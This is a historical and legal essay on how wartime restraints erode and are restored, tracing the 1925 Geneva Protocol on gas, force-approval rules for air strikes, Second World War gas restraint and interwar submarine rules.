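# Restoring wartime restraints after wars have eroded them

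## What counts as restoring a wartime restraint?

A wartime restraint is a rule or settled practice that limits how armed forces use violence in war. Some restraints protect particular people, such as prisoners, the wounded or the crews of merchant ships. Others forbid a weapon or a way of using one. Wars erode these restraints, and governments have restored them after some wars, much faster in some cases than in others.

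States moved quickly to restore the restraint on poison gas. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague had called on them to abstain from projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. *Gas Warfare* (Faith 2016) describes how little this restrained them. The French army used tear-gas grenades in August 1914, German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, the British did the same at Loos that September, and phosgene and mustard gas followed. Faith puts the number of people killed or wounded by gas at about 496,000 in the four countries with dependable data, excluding Russia. In 1925, less than seven years after the armistice, states signed the Geneva Protocol, a one-page treaty against using gas in war.

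The bombing of cities went differently. By 1945 air forces had burned out much of Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo and dozens of other cities, largely by area bombardment, which treats several separate military targets in a populated area as one target. No treaty banned area bombardment until 1977. Governments met in Geneva in 1949 to write new conventions for the victims of war, including one for civilians. But that convention did not protect civilians from the fighting itself, according to the United Nations' *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a history of the later negotiations.

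One ban took seven years to be signed, and the other took thirty-two. The signing dates alone don't show that either restraint was recovered, since they leave open whether either ban led any government to give up an advantage in a later war.

### Three forms of restraint, and how each erodes

A restraint can rest on international law, a habit between enemies, or an order inside one state. Erosion is the weakening of a restraint through open breach, reinterpretation, waiver or disuse, and it affects each of these three kinds of restraint differently.

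International law comes mostly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it, but a state can attach a reservation, a statement limiting what it accepts. Zanders (2025) explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that many governments attached reservations to the gas ban, declaring that they would no longer be bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. Customary law arises when states generally act in a certain way and believe they are legally bound to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) points out that custom matters most where no treaty covers a problem or where the state concerned never joined the treaty that does. According to Zanders, most governments and legal scholars now regard the gas ban as custom, so it binds even states that never signed the treaty.

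Breaking a legal rule does not usually end it. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict), Sean Watts, who teaches law at West Point, examines how a law of war can end. States can withdraw from a treaty, or argue that another party's serious breach or a fundamental change of circumstances has released them. They often break law-of-war treaties but have hardly ever tried to leave one in these ways. Watts argues that most breaches do not indicate what a state thinks of the rule. An army may have been negligent, or a government may have decided that compliance was too burdensome on this occasion. Breaches start to count as evidence that the rule no longer exists when they are deliberate, repeated and widespread, and other states do not condemn them.

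Lawyers call the end point of that process desuetude, when a rule loses its force because nobody enforces it. Watts describes two rules that are good candidates, though no government has repealed either. A 1907 convention obliges neutral states to intern any troops of a warring state that they receive on their territory. Today such troops pass through neutral countries or live on bases there without objection. The Geneva Conventions require warring states to accept neutral "protecting powers" as supervisors, but states have reportedly used this arrangement in only five conflicts since 1949.

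Michael Glennon, another legal scholar, has a harsher theory. According to his abstract, reproduced in Anderson (2005), *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"*, enough violation of a treaty or customary rule replaces it with a new rule of complete freedom of action. The gas case fits the strong version of this theory poorly, since four years of mass violation led to a firmer ban. The bombing of cities fits it better, at least for the three decades in which no treaty forbade what the air forces had done. Glennon does allow that whether a rule dies depends partly on whether the social norms underneath it survive.

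A government can weaken a rule by reinterpreting it while still claiming to respect it, which is less noticeable than openly breaking it. The 1899 declaration covered projectiles, for example, but at Ypres the German army released chlorine from storage cylinders and relied on the wind to carry it. On a narrow reading, the attack fell outside the declaration.

An informal practice between enemies has no text to dispute. The usual example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where opposing units in some sectors kept unofficial truces, shelling little and leaving each other in peace for hours or days. According to Open Library's summary of Tony Ashworth's study of this "live and let live" system, it made some stretches of the Western Front quiet while others saw almost constant fighting. The high commands on both sides forbade it. Such a practice lasts only while each side expects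 the other to continue it. A single raid or a new colonel can end it, and neither side can take a complaint to a court or conference. Presumably, it can also resume just as quickly.

The remaining form is orders within a state or its armed forces. The most important here are force-approval rules, which set who must agree before anyone uses force. These need no cooperation from the enemy, but they are the least secure form of restraint because whoever issued the order can usually replace it, often in secret.

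### The legal terms behind the bombing rules

Disputes about bombing depend on a few ideas now set out in Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that banned area bombardment (text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs). Distinction is the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. Because the definition depends on the circumstances, a bridge that carries tanks this week may be a lawful target but may no longer be one after the army has left.

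The rule of proportionality bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage, even when the target is lawful. A weapons factory is generally a military objective, but the ICRC insists that its workers remain civilians, so an attacker has to weigh their likely deaths. There is no formula for "excessive", and the ICRC concedes that the decision depends on subjective value judgements, especially when both the gain and the harm are uncertain.

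A reprisal is a normally unlawful act that a state uses to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. The ICRC describes it as a means of enforcement, allowed only under very strict conditions and increasingly outlawed. Protocol I bans reprisals against civilians altogether. Reprisals complicate the study of erosion because the threat of one may deter an enemy from breaking the law, but each side can also describe its own violations as responses to the other's, and the restraint then erodes while both sides claim to defend it.

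### Two tests

States or officials restore a restraint in text when they restate it in a treaty, law or order after someone has broken or dropped it. Warring parties restore it in practice when they obey it in a later war even though they could have gained from breaking it. These are working definitions for comparing cases, not legal terms. A treaty in force binds whether or not anyone has yet obeyed it under pressure, but whether a rule is binding is a separate question from whether it has been restored.

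The governments that wrote the gas ban wanted both kinds of restoration. In the preamble, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text* (1925), they sought a prohibition "binding alike the conscience and the practice of nations".

A restraint can be restored in text but still fail in practice. In an invented example, two states share a strait that an old treaty forbids them to mine. Both mine it anyway in their first war, sinking ferries and fishing boats. When peace comes, they sign a stricter treaty. Ten years later they fight again, and within a week one of them mines the strait to block a landing. The treaty is still in force and other governments protest.

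Suppose instead that the two never sign a new agreement. In the second war both hold large stocks of mines, and one of them could plainly stop the landing by laying them, but neither lays any. The restraint has then been restored in practice. If the second war takes place in mountains far from the sea, however, the lack of mines in the strait isn't evidence of restoration, which is why the definition requires that the parties could have gained by breaking the restraint.

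A government passes the practice test whether it holds back out of scruple or only because it fears retaliation, although the fearful government may behave differently against an enemy that cannot retaliate. Restoration can also be partial, with a rule holding between great powers but not protecting people elsewhere. The gas ban bound its parties only towards one another, and Zanders notes that it placed no limit on a state fighting a non-signatory, a colony or an insurgent group.

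Evidence is the harder problem. The ICRC observes that it is much easier to establish that someone tortured a prisoner than that the bombing of a school broke the law. The legality of an attack depends on what the attacker aimed at and expected beforehand, not on the damage, and warring parties do not publish their plans. Judgments about whether warring parties follow a rule will therefore be firmer for a weapons ban, where the main question is whether anybody used the weapon, than for proportionality, where two honest investigators can examine the same damage and disagree.

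The text of a rule should still be tested separately from practice, even when practice lags behind. Glennon is skeptical of rules that exist only on paper, but in the conclusion that Anderson excerpts, he accepts that pretending a rule exists can reinforce it or even create it for a while. He thinks this is a bad bet in the long run, because a rule without the conditions to support it will fail and discredit other law. Whether he is right depends partly on what happened to particular rules.

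### How one air strike gets approved

Force-approval rules are the least visible of these restraints, so it helps to follow one hypothetical strike, on a militia headquarters in a city, through the American system. Two documents describe most of that system. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) is a briefing that later became a court exhibit, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the targeting doctrine for all the services.

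Someone must first nominate the building as a target. Staff open a file on what it is, where it stands and what the enemy uses it for, and intelligence officers check whether the evidence supports the file. A board then validates the target, asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. A no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. Intelligence agencies outside the command may also examine the file, which is called vetting. In the 2009 briefing, the agencies vote and advise on each target. In the 2018 doctrine, vetting is optional, and an unfavourable answer does not restrict the commander's authority to attack. This difference may not reflect a real loosening, since one source is a slide deck and the other a formal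 doctrine, but a real loosening could produce the same difference.

A military lawyer advises throughout on the law of war and the rules of engagement but has no veto. Hvylya's *The Ultimate Lawyer Is the Commander*, which relays reporting by *The Economist*, cites a former American commander who sees the lawyer's job as explaining the consequences of a strike and leaving the decision to the commander.

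Analysts next estimate civilian harm, a process with up to five levels. They first mark out the danger area around the building, where the weapon could hurt people. If nothing civilian lies inside it, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise, they move up a level and try to reduce the danger by using a different weapon, a delayed fuse or another direction of approach. They estimate casualties only at level five, using the size of the affected area, the likely population density there by day or by night, and a casualty multiplier.

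A teaching slide by Van Hoofstat (2017) shows how a casualty estimate can limit a plan. In a scenario set in Tripoli, the entry for a headquarters has a level-five estimate that appears to mean 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and it carries the restriction "Night time attack only". These numbers are less certain than they look. The Joint Staff acknowledges that the method does not account for weapon malfunctions, delivery errors, or passers-by.

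The estimate then helps determine who must approve the strike, because under the rules of engagement that authority depends on the level of expected harm and the type of target. In an invented example, a one-star general could approve a strike with a low estimate, but any strike expected to kill civilians would need a three-star general's approval. Targets above a set threshold, normally those with a high level-five estimate, count as "sensitive" and need the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President. The commander with the required authority approves or refuses the strike, and staff pass the decision to everyone involved.

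Nearly all of these restraints can loosen without any change to a treaty. A headquarters can lower the rank required for approval from a three-star to a one-star officer, or raise the number of expected deaths that a given officer may accept. It can drop vetting or grant pre-delegation, which is advance permission for lower commanders to use force without asking again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff included a waiver in their doctrine, which commanders are to follow except when, in their judgment, "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise".

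The two tests also apply to force-approval rules. Such a rule is restored in text when a new order puts back the old rank or threshold. It is restored in practice when, in a later war, officers who could have struck at once send the request up and wait, and sometimes lose the target. Both tests are harder to apply here, because the orders are often classified and a strike that a general refused leaves no physical evidence for investigators.

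## How was the ban on poison gas rebuilt after 1918?

Governments rebuilt the ban on poison gas largely in public, at conferences that mostly kept minutes, so its recovery is easier to trace than that of secret orders about who may approve a strike. The victors of the First World War imposed a ban on Germany in 1919. The League of Nations considered a wider ban in 1920 but set it aside, and five naval powers signed one in 1922 that never came into force. Governments finally succeeded at Geneva in 1925, with a ban that began as a proposal about gas exports.

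### The rules that failed in 1915

The 1899 peace conference at The Hague produced two rules on toxic weapons. Its regulations for war on land forbade poison and poisoned weapons, and the delegates adopted that ban without discussion. They argued at length over the other rule, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, in which states agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. A second Hague conference repeated the ban on poison in 1907.

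The declaration was weak from the start. Besides the loophole for cylinders, it covered only projectiles with no other purpose, which arguably left out a gas shell that also threw splinters. It bound its parties only in wars against one another, and it lapsed once an outsider joined such a war. The United States did not join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that nobody had yet tried such gases and that they might decide a future war without causing needless suffering. Britain then declined to sign as well, because the American refusal meant there was no consensus. By its own terms, the declaration stopped binding anyone when the United States entered the war in 1917, if not earlier.

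It is unclear whether the older ban on poison covered gas anyway. The commentary on the *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* in lagen.nu, a Swedish legal database, treats the declaration as one application of the customary rules against poison and unnecessary suffering. Zanders thinks that people at the time associated poison with natural toxins and a murky past, but saw asphyxiating gases as new products of chemistry and industry, so gas gradually fell outside the customary ban. His reading fits the later negotiations better, since in 1925 a committee of lawyers could not agree that gas was illegal.

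There is no reliable total for the war's gas casualties. NTI's analysis of the Protocol gives more than 100,000 deaths and more than a million casualties, over twice Faith's count for four countries. Even Britain's official figures are doubtful. They list 180,983 soldiers as gassed, of whom 6,062, or 3.3 per cent, died. But documents declassified much later showed that these figures omit whole categories of casualties, according to Zanders, and in the 1920s nobody had data on long-term illness. The British total is therefore too low, and the death rate could be too high or too low, depending on how many of the uncounted men died.

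Defenders of gas argued that it was more humane than shells or bullets because it killed only about one in thirty of the men it injured. An American magazine was still making this case in 1935, when it reported that 24 per cent of US soldiers wounded by bullets or shrapnel had died, against 2 per cent of those gassed. Opponents pointed to the suffering of individual victims and to the civilians behind the lines whom drifting clouds of gas had reached.

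By 1918 gas had become routine. High commands had given field commanders advance authority to fire gas shells. Masks and training protected soldiers from the worst effects, and many saw gas as another nuisance, like rats, rain and shelling. When the ICRC appealed against gas in February 1918, both sides questioned its motives. Zanders concludes that opposition to gas was less widespread than most accounts suggest. If he is right, horror at the trenches does not by itself explain the later ban, and it is less surprising that the ban took nearly seven years.

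### A ban for Germany alone

The first post-war text on gas applied to the losers. Article 171 of the Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from making or importing asphyxiating, poisonous and other gases, their use "being prohibited". The drafters dropped the old reference to projectiles and added "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", which closed the gap that the cylinders at Ypres had exposed. They also treated the ban on use as existing law, without naming that law, and diplomats later relied heavily on the words "being prohibited".

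Article 172 of the Treaty of Versailles gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its explosives and toxic substances. The Allies had commercial as well as military reasons for wanting this. German firms held a near-monopoly of the world dye market, and the same industry had made the country's war gases. In April 1919 Britain proposed that Germany hand over every chemical process it had used to make such substances during the war. President Woodrow Wilson suspected that the Europeans were after trade secrets and refused, although the American chemical industry lobbied him hard in the name of national security. Britain then proposed a version that included a right to inspect German plants, but the negotiators left inspection out of the final article.

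The Allies kept their own gas and the factories that made it, but a ban on Germany alone was awkward to defend in the League of Nations, which hoped to include every country. The preamble to the treaty's military clauses presented German disarmament as a first step towards limiting the arms of all nations, so smaller members of the League could reasonably ask when the other countries' arms would be limited too.

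### Why the League held back

In July 1920 Britain raised the use of gas with the Council of the League of Nations. That October the Council's military advisers, all serving officers, called gas a "fundamentally cruel method of carrying on war", but said that using it against combatants was no crueller than some other common methods. Using it against anyone else would be "barbarous and inexcusable". They did not believe that peacetime limits on production would prevent wartime use, and they ruled out any ban on laboratory research. They left others to decide whether the law should prohibit gas.

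The condition about combatants undermined their conclusion. The advisers' president told the Council that gas harmed civilians as well as troops because nobody could confine it to a well-defined area. If so, the use the officers found tolerable would seldom occur. France argued that the Council could not go beyond existing law, but accepted that it had to express some opinion because the press knew gas was on the agenda. So the Council condemned poison gas and asked the officers to study how to control its production.

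Many of the League's politicians, diplomats and lawyers were also reluctant, for a different reason. The Covenant, the League's founding treaty, gave it the tasks of reducing armaments and settling disputes, but no mandate to write rules for fighting. Several delegates believed that the League existed to abolish war and should not try to make one kind of war more acceptable. When Colombia suggested in 1922 that the League draft its own convention against gas, Norway's delegate replied that humanity could abolish war but not humanise it. This view had some force, since the Hague rules had done so little once the fighting started in 1914.

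A similar dispute divided the campaigners against gas. Some wanted governments to prepare shelters and equipment to protect civilians. Those who sought a total ban thought that preparing in this way meant accepting that gas warfare was possible. In both disputes, a measure that would reduce harm also seemed to concede that the harm would happen.

The abolitionist case would have been stronger if abolition had been near, but by the end of 1924 the League had little to show on disarmament or mutual defence. The gas ban of 1925 turned out to be its only achievement in weapons control.

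### Washington overrules its experts

The next attempt took place outside the League, which the United States had not joined. Between November 1921 and February 1922, the American government hosted Britain, France, Italy and Japan in Washington for talks on limiting their navies, and a subcommittee of experts from the five countries discussed poison gas. The subcommittee kept no minutes, but its memorandum of 6 January 1922 came close to legalising the weapon.

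The experts thought gas so powerful against an unprepared army that no state could risk a ban which an unscrupulous enemy might break. They added that high explosives give off similar gases, so after the first battle each side might find apparent gas casualties and use them as an excuse to launch a full gas attack. Governments could not supervise research, and peacetime industry needed several of the chemicals. The experts thought the only workable limit was a ban on using gas against cities and other large groups of civilians, which would leave armies and fleets free to use it on each other. The American, British and French members, who knew the most about gas, were the most certain that it was a weapon like any other.

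The American delegation rejected this conclusion, although its own experts had backed it. President Warren Harding had given the delegation an advisory committee drawn from prominent national organisations to connect the conference with the public. The committee wanted chemical warfare abolished as cruel, unfair and dangerous to civilians. After the chairman read out its report, Elihu Root, a former Secretary of War and Secretary of State, offered a resolution against any use of gas in war. He cited Article 171 and the Hague agreements as evidence that such a ban already existed. The other four powers supported him the next day.

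Root agreed with the experts that governments would break rules about weapons under the stress of war, but he told the conference that he expected public opinion to punish them with "national ruin". He thought this would work only if the rule was clear and simple, because the public could not judge cases with complicated and disputed facts. His argument is a reason to prefer a flat ban to the experts' partial one, under which the two sides could have argued after every attack about how close the civilians were. But public opinion would do little to protect an unprepared army whose enemy had just broken the ban.

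The resolution became Article V of a treaty that also restricted submarines. The US Senate approved the treaty without dissent, and NTI's analysis suggests this may have been because a senator had sat on the delegation. The treaty needed all five ratifications, but France objected to the submarine articles and never ratified it, so the gas article never took effect. The United States had promised to invite every other country to join once the treaty was in force, so those invitations never went out. Five Central American states adopted the idea in 1923 by putting a similar article into their own convention, which came into force the following year.

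### Robert Cecil's campaign

Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician who had helped to design the League, was its most persistent opponent of gas. In 1921 he represented South Africa in the Assembly, where every member state had one vote and the press followed the debates. Using the military advisers' findings against them, he argued that if gas was a great evil and nobody could confine it to soldiers, aircraft with poison bombs might soon destroy whole civilian populations. He proposed asking scientists to publish their work on war gases, because he believed that a weapon would be impractical to use if nothing about it was secret.

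The Assembly approved the plan, but it failed. In 1922 the League's committee on intellectual cooperation replied that it knew of no way to persuade scientists to publish. Cecil then made a smaller request, for a group that would describe what gas could do in a future war without revealing how to make it. Zanders considers this change important because it moved the issue of gas from the laws of war, which the League did not want to develop, to armaments and national security, which were its proper business.

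The new group consulted thirteen scientists and received eight replies. It reported that nobody had found a way to protect civilians, and warned that a hostile neighbour with a large chemical industry could prepare in secret and then attack an unprepared population. The Assembly wanted the findings widely known, but the League never officially released the report. In September 1924 the Council left publicity to the member governments, and as far as Zanders knows, none published it. Cecil had failed to inform the public, but he had kept gas on the agenda for four years, and delegates used the scientists' evidence the following spring.

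Meanwhile armies went on using gas. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) lists British use of a chemical weapon against Bolshevik forces in 1919, Spanish use of several agents against Berber rebels in Morocco from 1921, and French bombing with mustard agent near Fez. There were also claims that Britain used gas from the air in Iraq and on India's north-western frontier. Supporters of chemical warfare cited the colonial campaigns as proof that gas worked. According to Zanders, they usually left out that the people under attack had almost no protection and could not retaliate with gas.

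### From an export ban to a ban on use

The ban came out of a conference on regulating the arms trade, which opened in Geneva on 4 May 1925. An earlier arms-trade treaty, signed in 1919, had failed because the United States would not ratify it, and the League of Nations had worked hard to bring the Americans to a second attempt. Without that refusal there would have been no conference in 1925, as Zanders points out, and quite possibly no gas ban.

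On 7 May the head of the American delegation, Congressman Theodore Burton, proposed that states stop exporting gases intended for war. He acknowledged two difficulties. Somebody would have to distinguish war gases from industrial ones, and countries that made no gas would be unable to buy it while producers kept theirs. General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland immediately asked the conference to treat germ warfare in the same way. Hungary wanted an exception for protective equipment such as gas masks, but withdrew the request after critics objected that rules about defence would imply that gas warfare remained possible.

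The technical committee could not resolve Burton's first difficulty. Its rapporteur, the Italian general Alberto de Marinis, drew on the scientists whom Cecil's group had consulted. André Mayer, a French professor, had written that most of the substances were common materials that industry made in large quantities. Joaquin Zanetti of Columbia University had written that factories could switch to war production "almost overnight". Colonel Réquin of France thought that states might at best ban the export of certain filled gas shells, but could never ban the export of the chemicals themselves.

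Smaller states cared more about the second difficulty. In the 1920s many governments worried less about how many countries had gas than about one country having it when its neighbour did not. Some even thought that helping weaker states acquire it was good for their own security. The Turkish delegate, Colonel Mehmed Tevfik, warned that if some states prepared for gas warfare in peacetime, others would have to import what they needed. He wanted any victim of gas to have the right to use it in return. An export ban would have left such a country unable to retaliate unless it built its own factories, which would have conflicted with the League's efforts to reduce arms production. The British delegate, Colonel Lowe, said that "merely to prohibit the export of gas would not prevent its use".

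The lawyers had to consider whether international law already prohibited the use of gas. The draft convention let governments license exports only of arms whose use was not prohibited, so if gas was already illegal, the existing draft would cover it. A three-man subcommittee spent eight days on the matter and could not agree on one course. Titus Komarnicki, the Polish delegation's legal adviser, regarded the Washington treaty as a moral condemnation and an attempt to make law. Zoltán Baranyai of Hungary replied that Article 171 expressly prohibited every party to the Versailles treaty from using gas. Hungary had an obvious interest in that reading, because its own peace treaty denied it gas weapons. The lawyers sent four options back to the main committee and took no further part.

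By 27 May the technical committee had given up on the export ban. Its members agreed that controlling the trade was pointless unless states first renounced the use of gas, and de Marinis said that international law had no such rule. But the delegates had no instructions to create one, and the Soviet Union had declined to attend. They recommended a special conference, which the Soviet government might attend.

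Colonel Lohner of Switzerland objected to the delay. On 5 June he argued that the ban on gas was already binding, since most of the states present had joined the 1907 Hague convention or signed post-war treaties against gas. He conceded that the conference had no mandate to make new law, but he believed it could declare the existing law. This argument gave delegates who lacked instructions a way to proceed. Its weakness was that the lawyers had just spent eight days discussing the existing law without agreeing on it.

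Burton then proposed that the conference turn the gas article of the Washington treaty into a separate agreement, open for any country to sign. If the delegates would not act, President Calvin Coolidge was ready to call a conference of his own. Almost every speaker supported the Swiss and American proposals. Norway repeated that the League should be abolishing war, and France agreed and renewed its demand for collective security, but Norway promised not to stand in the way and France did not block the text. Within days, a drafting committee had a version ready that, unlike the Washington treaty, did not mention submarines. The committee could work that quickly because the main naval powers had signed nearly the same words on gas three years earlier.

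The draft no longer covered germ warfare, and on 8 June Sosnkowski asked for it to be included again. He argued that germs were cheaper and easier to make than gas, and that an army that released them could not control where they spread. Burton had no instructions on the subject but accepted at once. Poland had particular reason to worry, because typhus had killed more than 140,000 people there between 1916 and 1923 and the press was reporting rumours of a Soviet germ-weapons programme. Zanders doubts a later historian's claim that the Bolsheviks had deliberately spread typhus into Poland, but Polish leaders could fear the Soviets without believing it.

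The conference approved the final text unanimously on 10 June. The delegates who had the authority to sign it did so a week later, but only 26 of the 44 delegations had that authority before the conference closed.

### What the Protocol forbade

The Protocol opens by declaring that the "general opinion of the civilized world" has "justly condemned" gas and that most of the world's powers have already prohibited it by treaty. The second claim had less support than it seemed to. The Geneva delegates took it from Root's resolution, and Root had relied on Versailles and the Hague agreements. At Versailles the Allies had merely assumed that a ban existed. The only earlier treaty rule that dealt with gas by name was the 1899 declaration, which the United States had never signed and which had lapsed during the war. ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases*, a short reference entry, now traces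 the prohibition back to 1899 without a break. The lawyers of 1925 could not do that, but repeating the claim that gas was already prohibited probably helped to make it true. Glennon allows that a pretence can sometimes have this effect.

In the binding clause, states accepted the prohibition "so far as they are not already Parties" to earlier bans. This wording let them sign without settling the lawyers' disagreement over whether gas was already illegal. A government that thought it was could treat its signature as a confirmation, and one that did not could treat it as a new promise.

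The parties to the Protocol then agreed to be bound "as between themselves". This improved on the 1899 declaration in one respect. The declaration had lapsed for everyone when an outsider joined the war, but two parties to the Protocol remained bound towards each other whoever else was fighting. However, Zanders reads the phrase as making the Protocol a contract, under which a party that used gas lost its protection and its victim could respond with gas.

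Many governments attached reservations that went further, because they also released a state from the ban towards the allies of a country that used gas. France ratified with such a reservation in 1926. If it were at war with two allied countries, both parties to the Protocol, and only one of them used gas, France could use gas against both. The Netherlands, which joined in 1930, reserved a right to reply with gas but gave up germ weapons in all circumstances. Germany joined in 1929 without any reservation, although on Zanders's reading it could still have answered a gas attack in kind.

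Together, the contract and the reservations turned a text that reads like a complete ban into a ban on first use. The delegates had tried to restrict supply through the export ban but found no way to do so, and they set no limit on making or storing gas and provided for no inspections. A right to retaliate is of little use to a country without stocks, so the freedom to produce gas supported the threat of retaliation that was meant to deter its use. An army could accept the Protocol and still prepare for an enemy who broke it, which answered the Washington experts' first objection but not their warning about false alarms. A ban on first use depends on knowing who used gas first, and the Protocol created no body to determine this.

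The Protocol's wording also left room for argument about what counted as gas. The phrase "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" could be read to include tear gas, and in 1930 Britain read it that way. Forty years later, while American forces were using the riot-control agent CS in Vietnam, the British foreign secretary told Parliament that this was still Britain's view, but that CS was less harmful than the older tear gases and fell outside the Protocol. The United States argued that the Protocol did not apply to tear gas or herbicides. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3 that using any chemical or biological agent in war was illegal, with 36 abstentions, including Britain and France.

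The Protocol came into general force on 8 February 1928 without the United States, which had proposed it. The Senate's foreign relations committee had recommended it, but the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate did not vote on it. In 1949 the Senate returned it to President Truman, along with other old treaties it had not approved. The United States ratified it in 1975, after the Ford administration promised not to be the first to use herbicides or riot-control agents in war, with some exceptions.

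## Did the rules rebuilt after 1918 hold in later wars?

The failed Washington treaty of 1922 had covered submarines as well as gas, and governments restated its submarine rules in 1930 and 1936. The gas ban and the submarine rule therefore had a common origin and largely the same sponsors. Germany abandoned the submarine rule within seven weeks of the start of the Second World War, and the United States did so on its first day at war. Yet Germany, Britain and the United States never used gas against one another on the battlefield.

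### Gas against people who could not reply

Two countries had already broken the gas ban by then. *U.S. Ratification Failure*, a page in an online history exhibit, dates the first breaches of the Protocol to Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan's war in China from 1937.

Italian aircraft dropped mustard agent in bombs and later sprayed it over soldiers, villages, livestock and water supplies. Mustard burns the skin as well as the lungs, so a gas mask gives only partial protection, and few Ethiopians had one. Italy and Ethiopia were both parties to the Geneva Protocol. The Italian government called the attacks reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities, including the killing of a captured airman, and argued that the Protocol still allowed reprisals. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but its members added no penalty for the gas. Italy faced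 plenty of the public condemnation on which Elihu Root had relied, but it still conquered Ethiopia, and League members lifted the sanctions in July 1936.

Japan's case is legally different, although the exhibit also counts it as a breach. Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so it was not yet formally bound when its army used irritants, vomiting agents, mustard and lewisite against Chinese troops, who had little protection and no gas of their own. Some of the Japanese munitions are still in the ground. At a meeting in The Hague in November 2026, the Chinese delegation complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying them, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Apart from a few small incidents, Japanese forces did not use gas against the Americans or the British, who could have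 retaliated with gas.

### Why the main powers held back

In September 1939 Britain and France asked Germany whether it would observe the Geneva Protocol, and Germany answered that it would if its enemies did. All three had accepted the same text, which gave them a shared idea of what first use would mean. The restraint on gas covered only combat, and in the same years the German state murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans.

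Several commanders could have gained by using gas. In 1940 the British prepared to spray mustard agent on German troops if they landed in England, even if Germany had not used gas first. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces in the Normandy landings, later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach might have lost him his foothold. In 1945 American troops had to clear Japanese soldiers from caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective.

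Historians most often explain the restraint by fear of retaliation. In May 1942 Winston Churchill announced that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on Germany from the air. A few weeks later President Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning about China. The threat to Germany was credible because growing numbers of British bombers could reach its cities. German chemists had secretly developed nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but German experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had discovered them too. The attacks on Ethiopia and China fit this explanation, because neither country could retaliate.

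Fear of retaliation explains less well why the United States did not use gas at the end of the Pacific war. By 1945 Japan had almost no means of striking American territory with gas, though it could still have used more of it in China. American planners studied gas attacks on Japanese garrisons and cities, but no president approved one. Fear of retaliation also did not stop Britain and Germany from bombing each other's cities, although each could strike back.

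Another explanation is that soldiers disliked gas and were not ready to use it. Gas slowed an advancing army, which had to cross the ground it had just poisoned, and the German army still relied heavily on horses, which are hard to protect. None of the main armies was prepared for a long gas campaign in 1939. Unreadiness probably mattered a good deal in the first two years, but it cannot explain the later ones, when the Allies had large stocks close to the front. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying mustard bombs in the Italian port of Bari, and the leaking agent helped to kill more than 80 servicemen. The incident was close to the false alarm that the Washington experts had feared in 1922, but a medical investigator traced the burns to the ship's own cargo.

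The legal and moral ban is harder to assess, partly because the United States, which had the most gas by 1945, did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. A treaty obligation therefore cannot account for its restraint against Germany or Japan. Opponents of ratification in the 1920s included the American Chemical Society and the American Legion, the main veterans' organisation. According to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, the Legion's legislative committee appealed to the experience of men who had fought in the First World War and called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". But in June 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would never use gas first, and he described it as outlawed in words close to the Protocol's preamble.

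In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to calculate whether Britain would benefit from using poison gas, and he dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it because gas would not be decisive and would invite retaliation. He gave way, grumbling that he could not fight the clergy and the soldiers at the same time. The military case seems to have settled the matter, but he evidently expected the moral objection to cause him difficulty too.

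Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint between Germany and Britain. It explains American restraint towards Japan less well, where the reputation of gas as a forbidden weapon probably mattered more. The explanations also overlap, because the ban itself caused some of the unreadiness of 1939. A government that has renounced first use of gas has less reason to build stocks and train troops to use it. In practice, the ban was restored between the main powers but not for people who couldn't retaliate with gas.

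### The submarine and the merchant crew

The submarine rule placed a heavier burden on the side that obeyed it. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, a paper by Mallison and Mallison in a US Naval War College collection, reproduces the successive versions. The final one required a submarine to treat a merchant ship as a surface warship would. The submarine's captain could not sink the ship until he had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in "a place of safety". Lifeboats did not count unless the weather was calm enough and either land was near or another vessel could take the people aboard. The only exceptions were for ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

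A cruiser could do all this without much trouble, but a submarine had no room for prisoners and few men to spare, and one well-aimed shell could sink it on the surface. In the First World War Germany had declared large zones around Britain in which its submarines sank ships without warning. Germany claimed that the declaration gave neutrals enough notice to stay away, and that the zones served the same purpose as the Allied naval blockade. Britain and the United States rejected both arguments.

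At Washington, Britain proposed abolishing the submarine. Lord Lee, of the British delegation, called it "a weapon of murder and piracy" that could not rescue even women and children from the ships it sank. The French, Italian, Japanese and American delegations deplored what Germany had done but wanted to keep their own submarines. Root then drafted rules under which a submarine that could not capture a ship lawfully had to let it go. Anyone who broke them could be tried "as if for an act of piracy", even if he had acted on orders.

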